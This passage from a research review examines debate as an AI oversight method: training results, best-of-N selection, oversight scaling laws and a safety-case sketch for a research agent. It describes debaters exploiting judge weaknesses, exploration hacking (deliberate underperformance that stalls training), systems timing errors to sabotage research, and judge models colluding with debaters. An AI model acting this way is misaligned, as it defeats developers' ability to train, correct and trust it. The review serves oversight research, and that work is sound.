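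The reading experiments are harder to compare with these. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the debaters improved verdicts mainly by quoting a story the judge couldn't see. In mathematics, the judge can see the whole problem, so the debaters can help only by reasoning better than it does.

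## When a model of the debaters can be relied on

A stand-in for a future debater can be an ideal player, a person, a sampled model or a smaller trained model. It is reliable if it predicts what debaters do after training. Enough training runs now exist for a first check, but most appeared at about the same time as the stand-in studies they might confirm, so even where the results agree, the studies rarely predicted them in advance.

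### Predictions and training runs

The clearest forecast of how trained debaters would behave came from sampled arguments. In early 2024, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants did not. Later that year, Arnesen and colleagues trained both kinds of model and found the same contrast. This was a fairly easy test of the forecast, because both teams used questions from QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* similarly concluded from work with human debaters that debate should be worth using on hard tasks once models argue well enough. So far, results from trained models support this on the same kind of reading question.

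The table sets each stand-in against the training runs.

| Stand-in | What trained debaters also did | What it did not anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal player | The critic stopped conceding, because conceding cost it reward | Long critiques beat right and wrong answers alike |
| People | Debate beat consultancy on stories, and critics exploited ambiguous wording | The proposer wrote comments as if they came from the judge |
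| Sampled model | Proposers fooled the judge, and did so less with a critic present | Without word limits, the critic won almost every debate |
| Another trained model | Critics attacked right answers in both the Qwen and the Gemini runs | The judge's verdicts got worse in one run and stayed stable in the other |

Most of the surprises concern the judge. Researchers could work out what a reward favours without training anything, but they did not foresee which weakness in the judge a debater would find. An ideal player would also have exploited the judge's preference for long critiques if researchers had known to include that preference in the model.

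### When an equilibrium is a good guide

An equilibrium should predict trained debaters under four conditions, and each has held in some cases and failed in others.

| Condition | Where it roughly held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The players can work out good replies | The digits game, where a search tried 10,000 continuations before each move | Obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw |
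| Training reaches the equilibrium | The Gemini run, which settled without clear cycles | The prover-estimator runs, where the prover hardly changed |
| The rewards match the rules | The Gemini critic, which followed its reward and ignored its prompt | The prover-estimator runs, where the estimator's reward did not depend on the prover's gains |
| The judge errs as the theory assumes | The digits game, where the search tested each move on the judge itself | The Gemini judge, which favoured long critiques |

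The Gemini critic is the best case for this kind of analysis, because its reward alone would have been enough to predict what it learned. The same reasoning predicts that a proposer told to answer wrongly will drop the instruction, but not how long this takes. Kenton and colleagues report that it took about 20 per cent of the training run when there was no critic and the judge was weak.

Guan and Hou conclude from the prover-estimator runs that training may be unable to find a good equilibrium. They deny that model size explains the failure, but also list small models and limited computing among the likely causes. Their runs therefore don't show whether better players would reach the equilibrium.

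A small error in modelling the judge does limited damage if it stays small whatever the two debaters do. If the real chance of winning never differs from the assumed one by more than 0.02, neither debater can gain more than 0.04 by departing from the predicted equilibrium. But this condition has to hold even for arguments that nobody has thought of. If a single style of critique shifts the real chance of winning 0.6 away from the assumed one, that limit no longer holds, and training searches for such styles because it rewards winning.

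The game used in training can also differ from the one in the proofs. In the 2023 protocols, the judge checks and rules on a single disputed step, whereas the Gemini judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right. That answer may be correct even if Bob shows that one of her steps is wrong, so the judge has to work it out independently. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. It also makes their results, good or bad, only indirect evidence about the equilibria in the theorems.

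### What best-of-N can show

Best-of-N selection and a single training update favour the same outputs, but one update changes the model so little that the effect is hard to see. Arcadia Alignment therefore uses selection to show more clearly the direction in which training would push the model. In its experiments, selection often changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. On some tasks, selecting from only ten samples raised the win rate while lowering accuracy. The group considers a good result under selection necessary, but not sufficient, for training to work.

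*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) supports this view. It examines what happens when a model is optimised against a flawed reward. In Arcadia Alignment's summary, selection and reinforcement learning follow similar curves when true quality is plotted against measured reward, but reinforcement learning goes further along the curve. The slope under selection is therefore more informative than the accuracy selection reaches. If accuracy is already levelling off after 20 draws, a training run may lower it. Arcadia Alignment adds that the comparison is less straightforward with two players, because each changes the reward the other faces.

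When Khan's study came out, researchers disagreed about how well best-of-N sampling approximates training. One reader had expected the debaters to learn from the judge by gradient descent, and thought that results from sampling would generalise much less. Another replied that best-of-N is a really good approximation. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, considered it reasonable for moderate amounts of training, but expected real training to apply far more optimisation pressure and produce a wider range of skill.

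A calculation supports Valentine's position. Keeping the best of n outputs can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. If the model uses a certain trick in one answer in a million, the best of 20 will contain it at most 20 times in a million. Many training methods instead maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal result gives each output a probability proportional to

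(its starting probability) × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the trick earns 0.3 more reward than anything else and β is 0.02. The factor e^15 is about 3.3 million, so the trick ends up in about 77 per cent of answers. A real run might never reach that share, because the model has to try the trick before training can reward it. But Wells and colleagues point out in their account of training debaters that many small updates can gradually make a rare behaviour more common.

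Selection also misses tricks that help a little on every question. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.05 to the judge's score, while scores for different answers to the same question typically vary by 0.3. In a pool of 50 answers, ten of which use the tone, the margin of error on its effect is about 0.11, which is too large to detect the effect. Over 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 0.003. Training combines evidence from all those questions in one set of weights, while selection starts over on each one. Kenton and colleagues warn that even a small number of questions with an exploitable judge could therefore affect how a model behaves on the rest.

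In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, properly tuned best-of-N is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons. They also show that it remains open to reward hacking, and they offer a variant that provably prevents it. A developer who wants good answers might prefer the variant, but a researcher who wants to imitate a self-interested debater should keep the ordinary version to see what such a debater would exploit.

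### Does the critic have to be trained?

Results from sampling and training differ most on critics. An untrained critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiments but useless in the DeepMind team's preliminary training runs, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that it was essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Both groups measured the proposer's accuracy, so the results don't differ because the groups measured different things.

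| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the proposer | Best of up to 20 answers | A full training run | A long run finds more of what a fixed critic overlooks |
| Learning across questions | None | Yes | A way past the critic can spread to every question |
| Untrained critic | The same model as the proposer | A frozen model used through an API | The proposer may outgrow the critic |
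| Critiques of each answer | Averaged over a pool of 50 | One | Averaging cancels some of the judge's errors |
| Tasks | Programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs | Competition mathematics | A flaw may be easier to demonstrate in some tasks than in others |
| Judge | Gives a one-word verdict | Reasons first, then votes eight times | Probably little |

The last difference is unlikely to be the explanation. Arcadia Alignment tested it on the programming problems by letting the judge reason and sampling it eight times for each transcript. The proposer did better without a critic, but otherwise the results hardly changed.

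The amount of pressure on the proposer is a more promising explanation. In the blog post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. A frozen critic paired with a frozen judge is also a fixed source of reward. The pair may be harder to fool than the judge alone, but the proposer can still learn to exploit its flaws. Some of Arcadia Alignment's accuracy curves were starting to bend downwards, and it suggests that a better critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted one.

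Wu and colleagues' result favours trained critics, but their outside check stops a critic from gaining by bluffing. Where the critic only has to convince a judge, training improves its bluffing as well as its search for errors, so the net effect could be good or bad.

A decisive experiment would train the same proposer on the same questions, with the same judge and word limits, in four versions:

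- with no critic;
- with a frozen copy of the starting model as critic;
- with a frozen critic taken from the end of an earlier self-play run;
- with a critic that trains alongside the proposer.

If the frozen starting model keeps up with the co-trained critic at first and falls behind later, both groups are right about the amount of optimisation they studied. If it is useless from the beginning, the cause must be the tasks, the models or the averaging. If the frozen critic from the earlier run does as well as the co-trained one, the proposer needs a skilled opponent, but that opponent doesn't have to keep changing. The researchers would have to compare the versions after equal numbers of updates to the proposer, because only about half of each batch in the Gemini self-play runs trained Alice's solutions. They would also need several runs of each version, since debate raised peak accuracy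 by only about two percentage points in that experiment.

Cost need not prevent this. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of training with their open model cost about $250, so three runs of each version would cost about $3,000. Nested sampling of Sonnet's answers, critiques and rebuttals for Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions would cost about $14,000, or roughly $500 a question. The models differ too much for a fair price comparison, but nested sampling is not always cheaper than training, and its cost multiplies with every extra turn.

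### The starting point and the rules

Wells and colleagues divide the choices in a training run into two groups. The prompts and the model's initial weights set the starting point. The rules, meaning the order of turns, what each player sees and what the judge rewards, determine how play changes from there. They offer this as a loose way of thinking rather than a precise theory. In their view, the rules shape which equilibria are possible, and the starting point affects which one a run reaches.

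They expect findings about the rules to carry over better to larger runs, because longer training may erase the effects of a prompt but keeps applying the same incentives. The Gemini critic fits this expectation, since two quite different prompts led it to the same behaviour. Its resemblance to the critic trained by Wells and colleagues fits too. Wells and colleagues blamed their critic's false attacks on a reward that never favours honesty and on the critic speaking last, and they expected other models to behave similarly under the same rules. The Gemini critic had the same kind of reward and spoke last in the main experiment, and it also learned to attack almost every answer.

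But the starting point can matter for a long time. Training never stopped the Gemini critic that was instructed to argue for the wrong verdict from inventing errors, because stopping would not have increased its reward. A prompt's effect fades when it lowers the player's reward, but can otherwise persist. The initial weights matter too, because they determine what a model tries during training and how much it has left to learn.

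This helps in deciding how far to trust experiments without training. Measuring how often the judge is right about debates between untrained models shows only how accurate the judge is before training starts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) proposes a check of this kind, on the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's willingness to verify, before using debate to reward a model. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked far less of the work themselves once a critic had spoken.

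Such a check can rule out a bad set-up with little effort, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a set-up is good, since training may turn an informative critic into a persuasive one. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, but for the same reason they don't take this as evidence that rebuttals would be useless in training.

Another shortcut is to show debaters the results of earlier debates in their prompt and let them adapt. Wells and colleagues tried this and saw debaters reason openly about how to persuade the judge. This behaviour seemed to them unlike what reinforcement learning would produce, and they focused on training instead.

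### Extrapolating to a larger gap in ability

The gap between the judge and the debaters is modest in all these experiments. UK AISI asks how theorists should represent a "more capable" system when weaker models oversee stronger ones, and whether some plausible answers would make such oversight impossible. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers one answer based on Elo ratings.

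They give each model a general rating, g, from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They also give it a separate rating for each role in a particular game. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't play and its game rating is flat. Above a higher level, g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, and the rating is flat again. In between,

game rating = (rating at g₁) + α × (g − g₁),

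where α measures how much general ability helps in that role. The two roles can have different slopes.

For debate, the researchers used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four datasets. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge won by picking the right side. On three of the datasets, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, both were mostly flat. The debaters' ratings would stay flat if extra skill helped the honest and the dishonest side equally. The flat ratings suggest that better debaters would be no harder to judge, but some of the judge's improvement may come from already knowing more of the answers, especially on the general-knowledge questions.

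Engels and colleagues then consider oversight in a chain. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to succeed. In one example, the target is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, and both slopes are 1.

| Links in the chain | Chance that one link succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
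|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |

Smaller gaps make each link safer, but a longer chain has more places to break, so two links are best here.

The lines fitted to the debate data give an estimated 51.7 per cent chance of success when the target is 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates for the other three games are between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent. But a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time in a debate, so the debate estimate is barely better than chance, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the debate experiment were only 274 points apart.

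The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, that the links are independent, and that a model that passes one round of oversight can be trusted to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues also simulate dishonesty with prompts and don't consider debaters who cooperate against the judge.

The training runs conflict most with the assumption that general ability determines a debater's skill at the game. Training against one judge can make a model much better at winning without making it more capable in general, so its skill ends up above what the fitted line predicts. This happened with the Gemini critic when it had no word limit, and the flat line for debaters does not predict it.

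## From honest play in the game to an honest system

A developer who can predict how trained debaters will play still has to decide whether the resulting model is safe to use. The reasons for that decision make up a safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a model trained through debate, though they say the argument is not strong with current methods. Many of its details are hypothetical because some of the techniques it needs don't exist yet. The sketch still shows what else has to be true before good incentives in a game make a system safe.

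### Four claims about a research agent

The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company slightly better than people do. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data or hiding a bug in the code. Buhl and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the agent gives correct answers.

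The developer has to defend four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Signs that training has converged, and evidence that the debaters explored enough | Nobody knows how to get the evidence about exploration |
| At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judgement | People may share the same mistakes |
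| In use, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat higher limit, ε | Continued training on debates about the system's answers | Retraining takes time, and the system might interfere with it |
| With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would require | The system might choose when to make its errors |

Proofs about incentives apply mainly to the claim about errors at equilibrium, and they support only part of it. UK AISI writes in its summary of the sketch that debate needs enough exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human judgement before it rewards the right behaviour. Even then, the developer has to keep training the system while it is in use and confine it to settings that tolerate some errors.

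### Showing that the debaters play well

At a global equilibrium, neither debater could gain by changing its strategy in any way, while a local equilibrium rules out gains only from small changes. When rewards stop rising, a developer has evidence of a local equilibrium at most. Buhl and colleagues argue that if a local equilibrium falls short of a global one, the most likely reason is exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids moves that training would reinforce, though they call this view "mostly a hunch".

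A small example shows how a debater could block training this way. Suppose a critic earns 0.2 by staying silent about a flaw and 0.8 by reporting it. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same debate and reinforces those that earn more than the average. If the critic stays silent all eight times, every attempt earns the average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If it reports the flaw once, the average is 0.275 and that attempt earns 0.525 more, so reporting becomes more likely. But a critic that reports such flaws only once in a million attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of reporting even one in 100,000 attempts.

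The silent critic's reward would level off, just as it would at a real equilibrium, so a developer could mistake a debater's deliberate underperformance for convergence. The limit on errors would no longer hold, because it applies only at equilibrium. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist later reinforcement learning while still doing well on related tasks.

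For this reason the safety case needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for it. A developer could sample many arguments from a trusted model and see how much reward the best ones earn, which gives a rough minimum for what the trained debater should achieve. The developer could also keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. At an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, no new version of Bob can lower Alice's reward by much, so a large fall would show that training had stopped too early. But if Bob is a copy of the same model and is also holding back, Alice's reward will stay the same and the debaters will wrongly pass the test.

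One advantage of this approach is that the developer only has to detect unclaimed reward, and doesn't have to define or detect hidden motives. But it works only if the reward favours the right behaviour. The Gemini critic that won with very long critiques had explored well enough to find a weakness in the judge, and more exploration would not have made it more honest.

Training might also get stuck without deliberate resistance. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this, but hope that learning theory will provide some. In the 2026 Gemini runs, accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. The dominant-strategy protocol by Li and colleagues should help, but they have studied it only in theory. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI is also funding work at Stanford on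 an optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's weights) whose results follow a known probability distribution.

Current models may be too weak at debating to settle the matter. In a June interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that models' adversarial reasoning breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Irving, who had left UK AISI to co-found the research organisation Resolution, also said that no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale.

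### From winning debates to being right

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure called M. M follows every argument and counterargument to its end and has a person, or a model imitating one, judge each end point. Running M would take far too much work, so debate is meant to reach the same answers while following a single path.

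The safety case uses the incentive analysis at this step. A proof about a protocol should show that debaters who play well give nearly the same answers as M would, but it can't show that M's answers are true. Because the match is only approximate, the argument also has to be stable, so that small differences don't change the answer.

M could miss truths that an expert knows from experience but can't break into steps. Buhl and colleagues think this may be a particular problem in AI research. M could also accept a false claim that depends on shifting definitions, because each judge sees only one part of the argument. Cross-examination addresses this second problem, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, doesn't include it. They hope a later protocol will combine the two.

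Even if the structure of the argument is sound, the people who judge its end points can be wrong. In training, a model usually stands in for them, so the developer has to show both that people judge well and that the model imitates them well. A capable judge model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model could do this, but they are unsure whether such tests would work for more capable judges.

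### Mistakes that people share

Random mistakes weaken the incentive to be right but don't reverse it. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 20 per cent of the time whatever the arguments, the right answer still wins 80 per cent of its debates against a wrong one, so training favours it. Now suppose that on one kind of question, people find a certain fallacy convincing 70 per cent of the time. A wrong answer that uses the fallacy then beats the right answer in 70 per cent of their debates. More debates would only give a more precise estimate of this 70 per cent, and better debaters will find the fallacy more often. In equilibrium, debaters therefore give whatever answers judges reliably reward, including wrong answers that exploit a mistake judges share.

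Experiments can fail to reveal this weakness if their judges know things that the models don't. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods help, and concluded that the human evaluators' extra knowledge probably contributed to the good results. The evaluators' advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

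Buhl and colleagues propose comparing people's judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics. The results might not carry over to fields without known answers, where a developer could only look for biases that researchers already know about. It is also unclear how low the rate of shared mistakes has to be.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes changing the protocol so that it can withstand some of these mistakes without anyone knowing where they are. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1 per cent. Alice defends a claim as usual, but Bob may mark up to 1 per cent of all possible questions. Whenever the debate would put a marked question to a person, Bob writes the answer himself. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of mistakes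 of that size.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, so Bob can mark ten. Alice's claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers. If 66 support it, she still has 56 after Bob reverses the answers to all ten. If only 50 support it, one reversal defeats her. Under this rule, a claim needs the same kind of robustness that Chen and colleagues require for their single-prover methods, but here Bob chooses which answers to change.

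The 1 per cent limit is difficult to set because someone has to decide which questions count towards it. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer no protection. A developer can see which questions the debates end on, but still has to make an assumption about how well people answer them.

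The rule can also defeat true claims. One reader pointed out that a narrow claim may depend on only a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could mark every relevant one. The limit is also hard to set. One suggestion in the discussion was to estimate it by giving teams of experts more time on a sample of questions. Failing that, a developer could raise the limit until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but the limit would then depend on usefulness rather than safety.

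Bob also can't list the marked questions if there are too many. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Sample questions would test whether the copy rejects too many. The copy would have to settle on a policy before the debate starts, which could be very hard, and Irving does not know how to let it work out the policy gradually.

### Training that continues during use

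A model that answers correctly in training may behave differently in use, either because the questions are unfamiliar or because it was only pretending. In the sketch, debates therefore continue after the system goes into use. Every answer and action is debated, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the verdicts. Dropping the debates after training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to do, saves money but removes the correction that this safety case relies on.

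The argument for retraining comes from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. When the questions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before the developer can train on its result, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what the developer wants, to the order of

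ρ × k × √T.

Suppose the loss from a decision is at most 1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the formula allows an average loss of 1 per decision over the first 10,000 decisions, which is no better than the worst case. The average falls to 0.1 over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million. The early losses therefore have to be tolerable. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, later retraining could not undo it.

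The mathematical guarantee also requires a perfect objective and a simpler kind of problem than training neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but gives only informal reasons. Retraining is also risky because it may make the system more capable, so that it would need fewer bad actions to cause serious harm.

### What an error rate of 1 in 1,000 allows

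A system that gives 10,000 answers with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes ten errors on average. The consequences depend on what an error can do and whether the system controls where it occurs.

| Assumption | Result over 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Each error wastes an hour of someone's time | About ten hours lost |
| Any error causes an irreversible disaster | 99.995 per cent chance of disaster |
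| An error in one particular answer would cause a disaster, and errors occur at random | 0.1 per cent chance of disaster |
| An error in one particular answer would cause a disaster, and the system chooses where to err | Disaster whenever the system wants it |

The 99.995 per cent chance of at least one error in 10,000 answers is 1 − 0.999^10,000. Reducing it to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in a million. Even that would not help with a system that chooses its errors, because one deliberate error in 10,000 answers is only a tenth of what the 1 in 1,000 limit allows. UK AISI describes such control over failures as the worst case for safety, since standard learning theory treats failures as random.

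Buhl and colleagues accept that the remaining errors could be as harmful as possible, but argue that a few of them would not be enough for sabotage. Suppose the 10,000 answers are actions in 100 separate runs of 100 actions each, and sabotage takes three bad actions in the same run. If errors occur at random, the chance that any of the 100 runs contains three is about 1.5 per cent. But a system that made all ten of its errors in one run could carry out the sabotage without exceeding the average limit. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. It also needs the runs to be isolated, which is why the developer resets the datacentre. Copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

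The sketch adds a stricter check for the finished paper, which has to pass several debates in a row. If the results are independent, a false paper with a 30 per cent chance of passing each debate has about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing five. A sound paper with a 95 per cent chance of passing each debate has about a 77 per cent chance of passing all five. But if the false paper relies on a mistake that every judge makes, it could pass all five as easily as one.

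For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the system takes any of them. This could lower the error rate further, but they don't expect it to fully solve the problem. Low stakes for each decision don't guarantee overall safety. Christiano describes a world in which nothing large can change quickly, yet conditions get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

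### Whether honesty carries over

A system that answers correctly in debates might still act badly elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues list this as an open problem, and their argument for safety relies on continued training and a restricted setting rather than on the model having good values. UK AISI starts with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define precisely than good behaviour in general.

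Irving told 80,000 Hours about a case in which good behaviour did not carry over from one task to another. Around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it would write racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, but Irving thinks developers rely too much on this.

Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks then behaved dishonestly in unrelated settings. Debate training might therefore have wider benefits if it rewards cheating less, but Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested whether it reduces deception or scheming outside mathematics.

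An AI agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone could still mislead the people who rely on its research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a developer who uses AI agents to assess whether the next model is safe. Suppose ten papers all conclude that it is, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Debaters examining any one paper might find nothing wrong with it, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine related evidence like this.
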